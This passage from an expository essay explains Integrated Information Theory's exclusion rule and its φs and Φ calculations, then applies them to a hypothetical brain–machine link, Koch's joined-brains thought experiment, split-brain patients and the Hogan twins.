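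If separating the single unit loses 0.9 ibits and separating the two groups loses 2, the relative losses are 0.05 and 0.04. The cut between the groups is the minimum partition because its relative loss is smaller. φs is the actual loss from that cut, 2 ibits, even though separating the single unit loses less. Albantakis and colleagues note that this method correctly finds the division between two large groups joined by a narrow bridge of units, which is roughly the layout of a brain with an early link to a machine.

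For rings like the one above, Tanabe proves that the minimum partition always cuts two connections. This cut lowers the chance of all three units being ON from 0.42 to 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.19. The intact probability is 2.25 times as high, which is 1.17 doublings. Multiplying 0.42 by 1.17 gives a φs of 0.49. The cause side gives the same value.

### Noise, redundancy and fault lines

Marshall and colleagues calculated scores for small networks to show what limits φs. They began with intrinsic information, because a system that specifies little about itself can lose little when we cut it. Four interconnected units with no noise had 4 ibits on both the cause and effect sides. When the researchers made one unit noisy, so that it went into the expected state only 60% of the time, both figures fell to 1.95. The drop was this large because selectivity multiplies the contribution of the whole system.

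Redundancy had a similar effect. Giving one unit the same input-output rule as another meant that two different earlier states could have led to the present one. Intrinsic information fell to 1.5 ibits on the cause side and 3 on the effect side, even though the network still had no noise.

They then compared three networks of four moderately noisy units that differed only in their connections.

| Connections | φs (ibits) | Share of intrinsic information |
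|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical, with no obvious place to cut | 0.34 | 48.1% |
| Two tight pairs, weakly linked to each other | 0.15 | 21.2% |
| A group of three, with a fourth unit more loosely attached | 0.06 | 10.0% |

Marshall and colleagues call a weak place in the connections a fault line. In the last network, the links to the fourth unit were still two-thirds as strong as the links among the other three, but the whole network's φs was less than a fifth of the symmetrical network's. Attaching something loosely to a system can therefore produce a larger system with a very low φs.

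From these results it looked as though less noise was always better. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, changed this. They argue that if a system's next state is certain, it has no alternatives from its own point of view, and so it can't make a difference to itself. They measure the availability of alternatives by taking the probability of the specified state and counting how many times it would have to double to reach certainty. This is zero when the state is already certain. The revised formula is:

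$$\varphi_s(s)=\min\{\varphi_c,\ \varphi_e,\ ii\}$$

The first two terms are the losses at the minimum partition. The third, $ii$, is the revised intrinsic information, which can't exceed the old intrinsic information or the new measure of alternatives on either the cause side or the effect side. A system without noise now scores zero. For a single unit that tends to stay in its present state, φs is highest, at 0.427, when the unit's reliability is 74.4%.

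The three-unit ring still scores 0.49, because it is noisy enough that the new limit doesn't affect it. Albantakis and colleagues had calculated a φs of 1.74 for a more reliable ring, whose six units copied each other correctly about 98% of the time. Tanabe's formula for rings, which includes the revision, gives that ring about 0.16. All the 2023 scores predate the revision, which would lower some of the others too.

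Noise can also change which systems are complexes, meaning systems with a higher φs than any system overlapping them. Mayner and colleagues varied the noise in a network of six units without changing its connections. When the units were reliable enough, all six formed one complex. With more noise, the network broke up into complexes of two units each.

### Picking the winner

We have to calculate φs for every candidate system. A network of three units contains seven candidates, counting single units, pairs and the whole. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, a pair scored 0.17, all three units together scored 0.13, and one unit of the pair scored 0.04. The pair is a complex, which according to IIT is the physical basis of a subject. The whole network and the single unit overlap the pair and have lower φs, so they are not complexes. This rule relies on the principle that "what exists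 is what exists the most", where a system counts as existing more, as one thing, if its φs is higher.

We then set the winner's units aside and repeat the search among the rest, treating the winner as background. Each later winner needs the highest φs only among the remaining candidates. A set of units can therefore become a complex even if an overlapping set has a higher φs, provided that the overlapping set has already been ruled out because it shares units with an earlier winner.

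Marshall and colleagues applied this to a network of eight units, A to H. Strong connections joined the first five in a ring, with weaker connections across it. F was connected mainly to itself, and G and H mainly to each other. Weak connections linked these three groups. The network divided into three complexes:

- F alone, with a φs of 0.49
- A, B, C, D and E, with 0.12
- G and H, which were much noisier than the rest, with 0.06

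Many other candidates had a φs above zero but were not complexes. Some were parts of a complex, such as the group of C, D and E. Others contained a whole complex, such as the group of five plus G, or combined units from more than one, such as the group of A, B and H.

The researchers also built up the group of five one unit at a time. Intrinsic information rose with every addition, but φs stayed low for the first four units because cutting the inputs to the newest unit avoided the strong connections and so had little effect. The fifth unit closed the ring, which left no place where a cut would have little effect, and φs rose sharply. Adding a sixth unit from outside created such a place again, and φs fell. So φs doesn't rise or fall steadily as a system grows, and we can't predict from size alone whether adding a machine to Ruth's brain would raise or lower it.

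Oddly, the highest φs in the network belongs to a single unit, F. Because F has no parts to separate, IIT counts all its intrinsic information as φs. Cea and Signorelli (2025), in *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, object that this replaces φs with a different quantity that isn't enough for consciousness by the theory's own standards. The objection seems right to me as far as the formula goes, since φs is supposed to measure how well a system resists being cut into parts, and F can't be cut.

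We also have to compare candidates at different scales. We could describe the same brain tissue as molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and measure its changes over milliseconds or seconds. In principle, the theory selects the description with the highest φs, although each larger unit must itself be more integrated than anything inside it. Mayner and colleagues give an example with two units that each turn ON reliably only when both were ON before. Treating the pair as one larger unit gives a higher φs than treating them as two only when the error rate is above 9.6%.

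Nobody can do this full analysis for a real brain. The number of candidate systems roughly doubles with every extra unit, so even 300 neurons contain more candidates than the observable universe has atoms, and each candidate has a huge number of possible cuts. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units. Claims about which part of a brain has the highest φs rest on reasoning from its anatomy and from small models.

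### Ties

Two candidates can have exactly the same φs, especially in highly symmetric networks. If they don't overlap, both can be complexes. If they overlap and no other candidate has a higher φs, neither is a complex. Marshall and colleagues reason that a subject must have a definite border, and a tie gives no basis for choosing between the candidates' borders.

The search then continues without the tied candidates. Suppose A and B together score 0.3, as do B and C, while all three together score 0.2. The tie eliminates both pairs, so the set of all three becomes the complex despite having the lowest score. By this rule, if Ruth's brain and the joined system tied exactly, neither would be a subject, and some third set of units would take their place.

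Other ties are less serious. If two cause or effect states tie, or two cuts tie for the minimum partition, we use the one that gives the larger φs. Albantakis and colleagues list the treatment of ties and background conditions among the choices still open to revision.

### How much consciousness the winner has

φs determines which system is the subject, but it doesn't measure how conscious that subject is. For this, IIT uses a second quantity, Φ, which we calculate only after finding a complex. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) gives the same division: candidates compete in φs, and Φ measures the structure that the winning candidate specifies.

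To calculate Φ, we examine every subset of the complex's units. Some subsets have a cause and an effect within the complex that their own parts couldn't specify separately. IIT calls each of these a distinction. When the causes or effects of several distinctions overlap on the same units in the same states, they form a relation. Each distinction and relation has its own integrated information, and Φ is the sum. According to the theory, the structure formed by the distinctions and relations is the experience, and Φ is the amount of consciousness.

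φs and Φ can be very different. The reliable six-unit ring had a φs of 1.74 before the revision but a Φ of only 7.65, because each unit copied its neighbour and no larger subset specified anything of its own. Albantakis and colleagues compared it with another six-unit network, whose more varied and overlapping connections produced 27 distinctions, over 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452. But when they slightly changed the connections, the six units together had a φs of only 0.15, while four of them had 0.27, so the four became the complex. They point out that the full network could still produce complicated behaviour.

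Behaviour doesn't determine the winner either. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small devices that each count eight coins and then open a gate. They respond identically to every input and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. Two of them had a φs of 2, but their Φ values were 21.01 and 3.64. The third had a φs of 0 as a whole and divided into three tiny complexes, because one of its units sent signals to the other two and received none back. (None of the devices had any noise, so the 2025 revision would reduce the first two scores to zero as well.)

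Being larger or more intelligent therefore gives a system no automatic advantage over another that overlaps it. Even the potential for a much richer experience doesn't help, because a lower φs rules a candidate out before Φ is considered.

A unit can belong to the complex without being active. In another network, Albantakis and colleagues switched one of five units from ON to OFF, and all five still formed the complex. When they disabled the unit so that it could no longer change state, the complex shrank to the other four, and Φ fell from 22.26 in the original network to 3.35. Membership depends on what a unit could do to the others, so a silent connection may still affect where the complex's border falls.

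### When exclusion entered the theory

Tononi's papers from 2004 to 2009 used a weaker rule. A set of units with some integrated information could be conscious unless it was part of a larger set with more. A whole and one of its parts could therefore both be conscious if the part had more integrated information than the whole. Readers could reasonably conclude that two people in conversation formed a third subject, or that a country was conscious as well as its citizens.

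In a 2010 note, Tononi compared this view, which he called superposition, with an exclusion principle. He thought exclusion perhaps better fitted the intuition that each of us has a single, sharply bounded consciousness. He had adopted exclusion by 2012, and in 2014 it was a postulate of the next version of the theory, IIT 3.0.

The new rule makes a difference for Ruth when her brain is more integrated than the joined system. Under the old rule, both could then have been subjects, with Ruth inside the larger one, whereas now only Ruth is. If the joined system were more integrated than her brain, her brain would not be a subject in its own right under either rule.

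IIT 3.0 also selected the conscious system by a different measure, one that covered the system's whole internal structure and was closer to today's Φ. IIT 4.0 was the first version to use φs for this. Older discussions often say that the system with the highest Φ is the conscious one, which was correct at the time.

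## What the theory predicts as the link grows stronger

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and longtime collaborator of Tononi's, explains IIT's exclusion rule by imagining two brains joined together. He described the idea in a June 2025 debate with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, partly transcribed in Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment*. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a commissurotomy, an operation that cuts fibres between the two halves of the brain. Koch proposed the reverse, in which engineers would use something like Neuralink's device to add fibres, say 200 million, between his brain and Egnor's.

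At first, Koch said, he would see what Egnor was seeing, as if wearing an augmented-reality headset, and he would still be Christof. But if the number of fibres passed a certain threshold, there would be an abrupt change: "Mike will disappear. Christof will disappear." A single mind with four hemispheres, two mouths, four arms and four legs would replace them.

Koch had described the same event in his 2019 book *The Feeling of Life Itself*. In a passage GeekWire quotes, both his experience of the world and the reader's vanish, and "our death coincides with the birth of a new amalgamated über-mind".

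IIT predicts that Koch and Egnor would remain separate subjects at the augmented-reality stage. Signals from Egnor's visual cortex would change what Koch saw without becoming part of him, much as signals from a camera would. Koch and Egnor would each have a separate experience of Egnor's view.

The threshold for merging comes from the rule about overlapping systems. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Christof Koch’s*, the minds merge when the phi of the two brains as a whole exceeds the phi of each brain. The current version of IIT uses φs for this comparison.

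The joined system replaces the two brains as a subject only if it scores higher than each of them. Suppose Koch's brain scores 10, Egnor's scores 6 and the joined system scores 8. Koch's brain has the highest score, which rules out the joined system, so Egnor's brain also remains a subject even though it scores lower than the joined system.

The figure of 200 million is roughly the number of fibres in the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the halves of one brain, and not a calculated threshold. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) imagined making those fibres less and less effective. They predicted that a minimal change in the traffic would split one mind into two when the whole brain's score fell below that of each hemisphere by itself. They were using the older measure from IIT 3.0.

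If they are right, an ordinary corpus callosum is enough to make two hemispheres into one subject, but the same number of fibres wouldn't necessarily merge two people. The joined system would have to score higher than a whole brain, which already scores higher than either hemisphere. The callosum's 200 million fibres might therefore be too few, or they might be far more than necessary if engineers attached them in the right places. Egnor replied that twins joined at the brain already provide a natural test, but a different kind of bridge connects their brains.

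### Replacing the second brain with a machine

Koch did not expect a link to a computer to do the same thing, because he thinks ordinary computers have hardly any power to affect themselves as wholes. GeekWire reports that he compared such a link to having a search engine in your head. Neuromorphic hardware might be different, since its physical circuits resemble networks of neurons. Koch told Carroll, in *Christof Koch on Consciousness and Integrated Information*, that the formal argument against ordinary computers doesn't extend to neuromorphic hardware. We can therefore suppose for now that Ruth's AI runs on hardware that can belong to a complex.

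Nobody can calculate φs for a brain, so every value in this example is assumed. Ruth's brain alone scores 10 throughout, and the machine alone scores 2. The joined system's score rises as engineers widen the link. No other combination of neurons and machine units scores higher than these three candidates.

| Link | Brain alone | Machine alone | Joined system | Who is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
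| Narrow | 10 | 2 | 1 | Ruth, and separately the machine |
| Wider | 10 | 2 | 6 | Ruth, and separately the machine |
| Very wide | 10 | 2 | 9.9 | Ruth, and separately the machine |
| Slightly wider again | 10 | 2 | 10.1 | Only the joined system |

The joined system's score rises almost tenfold, from 1 to 9.9, without any change in which subjects exist. When it rises by another 0.2, both original subjects disappear. This happens because the theory uses φs only to compare candidates. At 9.9, Ruth is still as much a subject as she was before the operation, rather than 99% absorbed.

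Her experiences may have changed a great deal by then. The machine could send her pictures, sounds and answers all day, as in Koch's augmented-reality stage. But the experiences would still be hers, and the machine would be part of her surroundings in the same sense as her eyes or her telephone.

The machine remains a subject even when the joined system scores 6 and the machine only 2. As with Egnor, this is because Ruth's brain, which scores higher than both, has already eliminated the joined system. If Ruth's brain scored only 5, the joined system would have the highest score and would absorb both the brain and the machine. So, other things being equal, a brain with a high φs can have a wider link before it is absorbed than a brain with a low φs.

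The new subject's Φ could be much higher or much lower than Ruth's was, so a score of 10.1 doesn't mean that the subject is slightly more conscious than she was.

### When the brain takes in only part of the machine

The example so far leaves out candidates that combine Ruth's brain with only some of the machine. Let's add one, made up of her brain and a few thousand machine units next to the electrodes, and stipulate that it scores 0.5, 7, 10.2 and 10.4 at the four widths of the link.

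With these numbers, the joined system never has the highest value. When it reaches 9.9, the new candidate is already at 10.2 and has passed the brain. When it reaches 10.1, the new candidate is at 10.4. The subject is now Ruth's brain plus a few thousand machine units. The rest of the machine is outside that subject and might form one of its own.

This result is likely if the units near the electrodes have dense connections in both directions with her cortex but only loose connections to the rest of the machine. The weakest link in the joined system is then inside the machine rather than between the machine and the brain. The new units must also fit into the brain's existing loops. In *System Integrated Information*, adding the unit that closed a ring raised the group's φs, while adding any unit from outside the ring lowered it.

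Strictly speaking, Ruth has been absorbed in this case too, but that gives little reason for concern. Tononi and Koch expect the set of neurons in a person's main complex to change somewhat from moment to moment anyway. If gaining some neurons while watching a film doesn't end anyone's existence, gaining a few thousand machine units probably doesn't either. It is harder to say whether she could take in the whole machine through many small gains.

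### Why a one-way link cannot absorb anyone

Suppose Ruth's link only records. Her neurons affect the machine, but the machine doesn't affect them, so it is like the radio listener in the earlier example. Cutting the signals from the machine to the brain changes nothing because there are none, so the joined system's φs is zero however many electrodes the link has. φs is also zero if the link only stimulates the brain, because the brain then sends nothing to the machine.

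Albantakis and colleagues state that φs is zero unless the system is strongly connected, meaning that signals can travel from any unit to every other unit, directly or through other units. If the machine contains even one chip that receives signals but affects nothing else in the joined system, any candidate that includes that chip scores zero. The largest candidate worth considering is therefore usually smaller than the brain and everything attached to it.

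Noland Arbaugh's Neuralink implant only records, but he can see the cursor it moves, so a loop runs from his motor cortex through the implant and the computer to a screen, and back through his eyes. A candidate that included the whole loop might satisfy the condition and score above zero. But a loop is only a minimum requirement. Tononi and Koch report simulations in which pathways into and out of a main complex stayed outside it, as did loops that left the complex and came back. Albantakis and colleagues explain that cutting such a loop usually does far less damage than cutting through a dense network. Arbaugh therefore has no reason to worry about absorption, even if IIT is true.

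Closing a loop where none existed can have a large effect. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* proves a result about rings in which each unit takes input from itself and the next two units clockwise, and turns ON if an odd number of the three are ON. In a ring of 40 units, the whole ring has a φs above 4 in every state, and every smaller set of its units has a φs below 4.

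If we divide the ring into two arcs of 20, only six connections join them, three in each direction. Either arc alone scores zero, because signals between its units travel only one way. The six connections close the ring, and the whole ring scores highest, so even a very sparse link can produce a new complex.

We should be careful about applying this result to Ruth. Her brain is full of loops, so the joined system has to exceed a high score, whereas the ring only has to exceed low ones. The ring is also perfectly uniform, unlike a brain wired to a chip. The proof uses the 2023 formulas, and under the 2025 revision the ring's φs would fall to zero because it has no noise.

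### The possible outcomes

A two-way link can therefore have several results, depending on the wiring:

- Ruth's brain remains the complex, and the machine stays outside. Brains already contain something like this. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it don't report any loss of consciousness. Tononi and Koch explain this by its structure, which consists of small modules that work largely independently.
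- Her complex grows to include some of the machine's units, as in the example with a few thousand of them.
- The whole joined system wins, and neither Ruth's brain nor the machine is a subject any longer.
- Her complex shrinks or breaks up. The machine might weaken the connections within part of her cortex, leaving the rest as a smaller complex. Or it might capture some of her cortex, so that the winner is, say, her visual areas plus the machine. The rest of her brain could then form one or more complexes of its own.
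- Her brain and the joined system tie, as they would in the stipulated example if the joined system scored exactly 10. The subject is then some third candidate, perhaps her brain without one small patch of cortex.

The amount of traffic across the link doesn't by itself determine which of these happens. Albantakis and colleagues simulated six units arranged in three tightly connected pairs, with weak connections between the pairs. Each pair formed its own complex. An AI connected to Ruth in this way would be a second subject that she communicated with, if it was a subject at all.

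They also simulated a network in which all the traffic passed through a single unit. That network divided into four single units and a pair made up of the central unit and one other. Larger groups specified very little about their own past and future, because many earlier states could have led to the network's present state and many later states could have followed it. This suggests that sending all of Ruth's traffic through one relay would make absorption less likely, however fast the relay was.

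A larger machine isn't necessarily more dangerous either. Suppose we add a unit that switches ON and OFF at random to the earlier ring of three units, whose intrinsic information was 0.74 ibits. Each state of the whole is now half as probable, and the extra unit contributes no information, so the figure falls to 0.37. Another random unit would halve it again. Such units would also make φs zero because nothing connects them to the ring. Units with weak and noisy connections have similar effects to a lesser degree, so a huge machine full of them would lower the joined system's φs.

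### What strong input could do to the brain's own score

The example assumed that the score of Ruth's brain stayed at 10. A real link might lower that score, and the joined system's score would then exceed it at a weaker link. This is an inference from the formulas, and nobody has measured it in a brain.

If one of Ruth's neurons copies a neighbouring neuron correctly 75% of the time, and the neighbour is ON, cutting the connection lowers the chance that the neuron turns ON from 0.75 to 0.5. The intact probability is 1.5 times the cut one, or 0.58 doublings. The formula multiplies 0.58 by the intact probability, 0.75, which gives a loss of 0.44 ibits.

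Now we connect a machine unit, which is also ON. The neuron copies the machine half the time and its neighbour the other half, with the same accuracy. When we score Ruth's brain alone, the machine is background, so on the effect side we hold it in its present state. The chance that the neuron turns ON is still 0.75. But if we cut the connection from its neighbour, the chance falls only to 0.625, because the machine still drives the neuron half the time. The loss is now 0.20 ibits, less than half what it was. If the machine unit is OFF, the chances before and after the cut are 0.5 and 0.375, and the loss is 0.21 ibits, so the neuron's connection to the rest of her brain weakens by about the same amount in both cases.

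This calculation covers one connection and only the effect side. But if a machine drove a large part of Ruth's cortex like this, cutting the connections within her brain would make less difference, so we should expect her brain's φs to fall. In the extreme case, where the machine completely controls a neuron, the neuron's neighbours make no difference to it, so it can't belong to any complex that leaves out the machine.

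Suppose strong input reduces her brain's score from 10 to 7. A joined system that scores 8 could now absorb her, which it couldn't have done before. The same signals can weaken the brain as a separate candidate and strengthen the joined system, because they count as background for the brain alone but as internal connections for the joined system. If the link is one-way and only stimulates her brain, the joined system still scores zero and can't absorb her. But such a link isn't completely safe, because her own complex might still shrink or break up.

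Two points weaken this prediction. Bright lights and loud concerts also drive the cortex hard, and people remain conscious through them. This suggests that brains can tolerate strong input, though an implant could reach neurons that the senses don't drive directly. The 2025 revision also makes the direction of the effect less certain, because units that are too predictable now score badly. Albantakis and colleagues say that neurons are thought to interact nearly deterministically when background conditions are well controlled. If so, some unpredictability from outside might raise the brain's φs.

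### There may be more than one threshold

In Koch's story, two people become one mind at a single threshold, and the stipulated scores also rise steadily towards a threshold. But *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* notes that integrated information can jump when the wiring changes only slightly, partly because of the way IIT identifies the weakest link.

In the earlier example of two groups of five units, we found the weakest link by comparing losses per possible connection, with 50 connections between the groups and 18 around a single unit. Suppose separating the single unit always loses 0.9 ibits, or 0.05 per connection, and engineers gradually strengthen the link between the groups:

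| Loss from separating the groups | Loss per possible connection | Weakest link | φs of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.040 | Between the groups | 2.0 |
| 2.4 | 0.048 | Between the groups | 2.4 |
| 2.6 | 0.052 | Around the single unit | 0.9 |

Strengthening the link raises φs from 2 to 2.4, but strengthening it slightly more lowers φs to 0.9. φs falls, even though the groups are more tightly joined, because the system's weakest point has moved to a place where the actual loss from a cut is smaller.

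If the same thing happened to Ruth, the joined system might pass 10 and absorb her, then fall below 10 when engineers improved the link again. If her brain still scored 10, it would again be a subject. I find it hard to believe that anyone's existence depends on which of two cuts has the smaller loss per possible connection, so I am more inclined to doubt that part of the formula than to expect Ruth to come back. But anyone who uses the current formula to predict absorption must also accept these reversals.

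Her own brain activity could also move her back and forth across a threshold. φs depends on a system's state as well as its wiring, so it can change while the wiring stays the same. In the five-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues studied, switching one unit from ON to OFF changed φs only slightly, but near a threshold a slight change is enough to cross it. Suppose Ruth's brain stays at 10 while the joined system varies between 9.9 and 10.1 as its activity changes. Tononi and Koch suggest that a single experience lasts about a tenth of a second. On that timescale, Ruth could stop being a separate subject and become one again several times in the time it takes to say a sentence. Her memories would carry on through each change, so she wouldn't remember any gaps.

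## What split brains and joined twins show about merging

Nobody has joined a human brain to a machine tightly enough to test these predictions. But surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of some people's brains, and two sisters in Canada grew up with their brains naturally connected to each other. Doctors also sometimes put half of a patient's brain to sleep while the other half stays awake. In each case, we can ask whether the evidence supports an exclusion principle, overlapping subjects, or neither.

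### Two words and two hands

*Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* (Lövgren, 2025) describes an experiment that Roger Sperry reported in 1974. A patient whose corpus callosum had been cut looked at a point between two screens, which hid her hands. The word "key" flashed on the left and "ring" on the right for a tenth of a second, too briefly for her to move her eyes. She said she had seen "ring" and denied seeing any other word. She then felt for the matching object with her left hand and chose a key, although a ring and a keyring were also available. When the researchers asked what she had picked up, she said it was a ring.

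Signals from the left side of the visual field go to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. Signals from the right side go to the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech. So the patient's left hand responded to one word and her speech to the other, and nothing she did combined them.

Many neuroscientists conclude that split-brain surgery leaves two conscious subjects. Koch's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes "two conscious minds in one skull". In one case he recounts, a doctor asked a patient how many seizures she had had since the surgery. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. After several more attempts, she held up three fingers on her right hand and one on her left, and the hands began to fight.

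The philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers suggested another possibility, that one subject experiences both words together but can't use them together in speech or action. Lövgren replies that when someone can report something and act on it, the best explanation is usually that she experiences it. If she can never use two things together, the best explanation is that she doesn't experience them together. This rules out a single subject with a fully unified experience, but it leaves open whether there are two subjects or one subject whose experience is not fully unified.

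Pinto and colleagues' *Split brain* (2017) challenged the experimental evidence. Their patients, whose corpus callosum was completely cut, noticed objects anywhere in the visual field and identified them well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were highly confident. But they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of the visual field. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about these patients, compares this to a single viewer watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

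The review also explains how two subjects could look like one. The surgery spares many connections deep in the brain, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. One hemisphere may also pass hints to the other through tiny eye or face movements, which researchers call cross-cueing. In an extreme case, experimenters flashed a digit to a patient's right hemisphere, and he guessed it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him. De Haan and colleagues concluded that the evidence couldn't settle whether such patients are one subject or two.

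Tests of new patients have strengthened the classic findings. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people in Germany whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, BT, who had a small part of it left. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient showed where with either the same hand or the other one.

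| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct with the same hand | Correct with the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When the experimenters put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there, yet that same hand had easily located touches on its own fingers. Some of the patients with complete cuts later did a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a set of abstracts from a March symposium, reports that the neuroscientist Michael Miller found no sign of unified control. At the same session, De Haan defended the view that there is a single conscious agent.

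Some philosophers think a split-brain patient's experience could be partly unified. Structures deep in the brain, which the surgery spares, might produce a mood that is unified with the experience of "key" and also with the experience of "ring", even though those two experiences aren't unified with each other. If there are two subjects, they would then overlap by sharing the mood, which is impossible if Mørch's argument is right. But each hemisphere might have its own mood, and nobody knows how to tell one shared mood from two similar ones.

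Even if complete cuts do leave two subjects, this doesn't confirm an exclusion principle. The hemispheres don't overlap, so a theory that allows overlapping subjects can also accommodate two. The theories differ about what existed before surgery. Under an exclusion principle, neither hemisphere was a subject, and the cut turned one subject into two. If overlap is possible, both hemispheres may have been subjects all along, inside a third. De Haan and colleagues report that some critics doubt the two-subject reading because it seems to imply that both hemispheres were already conscious. An exclusion principle avoids that implication, which is a modest point in its favour.

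### One centimetre of fibres

*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that BT's surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped when an artery became congested. This left about a centimetre of the splenium, the rearmost part. BT passed every test and named four of the five objects that Bekir and colleagues put in his left hand, although they had expected his hemispheres to share what he saw but not what he touched. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in his two hemispheres was still widely coordinated, whereas complete cuts had badly disrupted this coordination in other patients.

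Koch told the March symposium that these patients support IIT's prediction of a threshold at which one mind splits into two. In his view, BT's surgeon stopped before reaching it. Koch also thinks the physical basis of everyday experience lies towards the back of the cortex, where the splenium connects the two hemispheres.

Either a threshold or a steep but gradual decline could explain the contrast between a centimetre of remaining fibre and none. Researchers would need to test people with intermediate amounts to tell the two apart. An earlier patient, JKN, showed some disconnection and may have had a smaller remnant than BT, although his doctors probably tested him within a year of surgery.

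A deeper problem is that BT's behavioural scores show that his hemispheres share information, but not that they form one subject. Behaviour depends on the signals that neurons send one another, and cutting a few fibres out of millions changes those signals very little. If IIT is right, such a cut could divide a mind without noticeably changing what the patient says or does. Behaviour could therefore break down well before or after one subject becomes two.

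Scans have a similar limitation, since two hemispheres can look connected just because they receive the same visual input. A Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2024) abstract reports that visual areas on opposite sides of completely divided brains seemed coordinated when patients had their eyes open, but not when their eyes were closed. Shared input can't explain BT's test results, but it could seriously mislead anyone scanning a person and a machine that received the same video.

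If BT is a single subject, a small fraction of the corpus callosum can be enough to keep two hemispheres united as one subject. That weakens the case for thinking Ruth would be safe with any link narrower than a whole corpus callosum, although the joined system would still have to score higher than her brain.

Time may also matter. A patient with a remnant similar to BT's showed partial disconnection when doctors tested him within six months of his operation, but Bekir and colleagues first tested BT almost six years after his. They suspect that BT's brain gradually rerouted signals through the remaining fibres, although they have no earlier tests to prove it. If they are right, a link's effect could keep growing long after engineers stopped adding electrodes, and Ruth might cross a threshold without any change to her implant.

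### What the Hogan twins share

Krista and Tatiana Hogan were born in October 2006, joined at the head. A band of tissue connects their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay and partly process signals from most of the senses. Cochrane (2020), in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, collects what documentaries and newspapers have reported about them:

- **Sight.** With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can say what is in front of either of Krista's eyes. Krista can do the same for one of Tatiana's.
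- **Touch and taste.** Each can tell when and where someone touches her sister. Krista dislikes ketchup and tries to stop Tatiana eating it.
- **Movement.** Tatiana can move Krista's right arm, and Krista can move Tatiana's left leg. Both seem able to control their own limbs too.
- **Pain and emotion.** Both cry when one is hurt, and their mother has never seen one happy without the other. But after Tatiana landed on her buttock while sledging, Krista said that she had felt it and it hadn't hurt.

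The twins also say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. As of 2024, Zohny and Savulescu knew of no test of this ability.

All of this evidence is thin. Cochrane found no thorough first-hand study in a scientific journal, and he warns that television producers choose the most entertaining incidents. Even simple facts are in doubt. Koch said in his 2025 debate with Egnor that the twins fall asleep at the same time, but according to a documentary Cochrane cites, one can sleep while the other is awake.

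Egnor brought up the twins to challenge Koch's prediction about joined brains. According to Mind Matters, he argued that the twins share sensations and emotions but have different personalities and don't share an intellect, which he considers immaterial. Koch answered that they have "two sets of independent cortical hemispheres" with a bridge only between their thalami. He said they would have a single intellect if a bridge joined the front parts of their cortices.

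Koch's answer is enough to defend his prediction, because IIT never implied that every bridge between brains would merge two people. The twins' separate intellects don't require an immaterial explanation, since each twin has her own cortex. But a joint intellect might need a different bridge from a joint experience. Koch places the basis of everyday experience mainly at the back of the cortex, so on his view a bridge there should matter more to Ruth than one at the front.

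Almost everyone who knows the twins regards them as two people. Cochrane agrees that they are probably two subjects, but he doesn't think their quarrels and different tastes prove it, since people with dissociative identity disorder may have several personalities and one stream of experience. A limb that only one twin feels able to move would be better evidence. If the twins are two subjects, then extensive two-way signalling between brains, including some control of another person's body, doesn't necessarily end either person as a separate subject.

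The harder question is whether the twins ever share an experience, such as a single pain that belongs to both, or whether each has her own copy. Cochrane illustrates sharing with a musical example. Both twins might hear the same note D, one with an F sharp and the other with an F natural. Hearing the D would be a single experience, but it would be part of two different overall experiences.

He bases his argument for sharing on how brains process information. No single place in the brain assembles everything before it becomes conscious, so he infers that we experience each feature where the brain processes it. Brains also tend to reuse earlier processing instead of copying it. When Tatiana feels an injury to Krista's arm, she draws on processing that has already happened in Krista's thalamus. That processing occurs once, so whatever pain it supports belongs to both of them.

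If Cochrane is right, IIT is wrong, because IIT never allows one piece of tissue to belong to two subjects. But the argument assumes that a stage of processing in the thalamus can itself carry part of the experience. Cochrane points out that stimulating sites in the thalamus can produce sensations, but the stimulation also sends signals on to the cortex, so the sensations might depend on what happens there. Copying in the twins wouldn't be especially wasteful either, since each twin already has a cortex that processes pain. A defender of exclusion can therefore say that the signal branches at the bridge and produces a separate pain in each twin.

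### Splitting without surgery

Sasai, Boly and colleagues (2016), in *Functional split brain in a driving/listening paradigm*, looked for something like a split brain in healthy people. As the review *Neural Correlates of Simulated Driving While Performing a Secondary Task* describes, researchers scanned the brains of 13 men as they drove in a simulator. The men either followed spoken GPS directions or listened to a radio show unrelated to the road. They drove equally well in both conditions, but the brain networks for driving and listening were less connected during the radio show.

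Tononi, who worked on the study, offered three interpretations in UW-Madison's *Your brain while driving*. The driver might have one stream of experience and pay little attention to the road, he might drive unconsciously, or his stream of experience might have split into two. A writer for Discover objected that another part of the brain could be combining the output of both networks, in which case we could learn little about consciousness from their separation.

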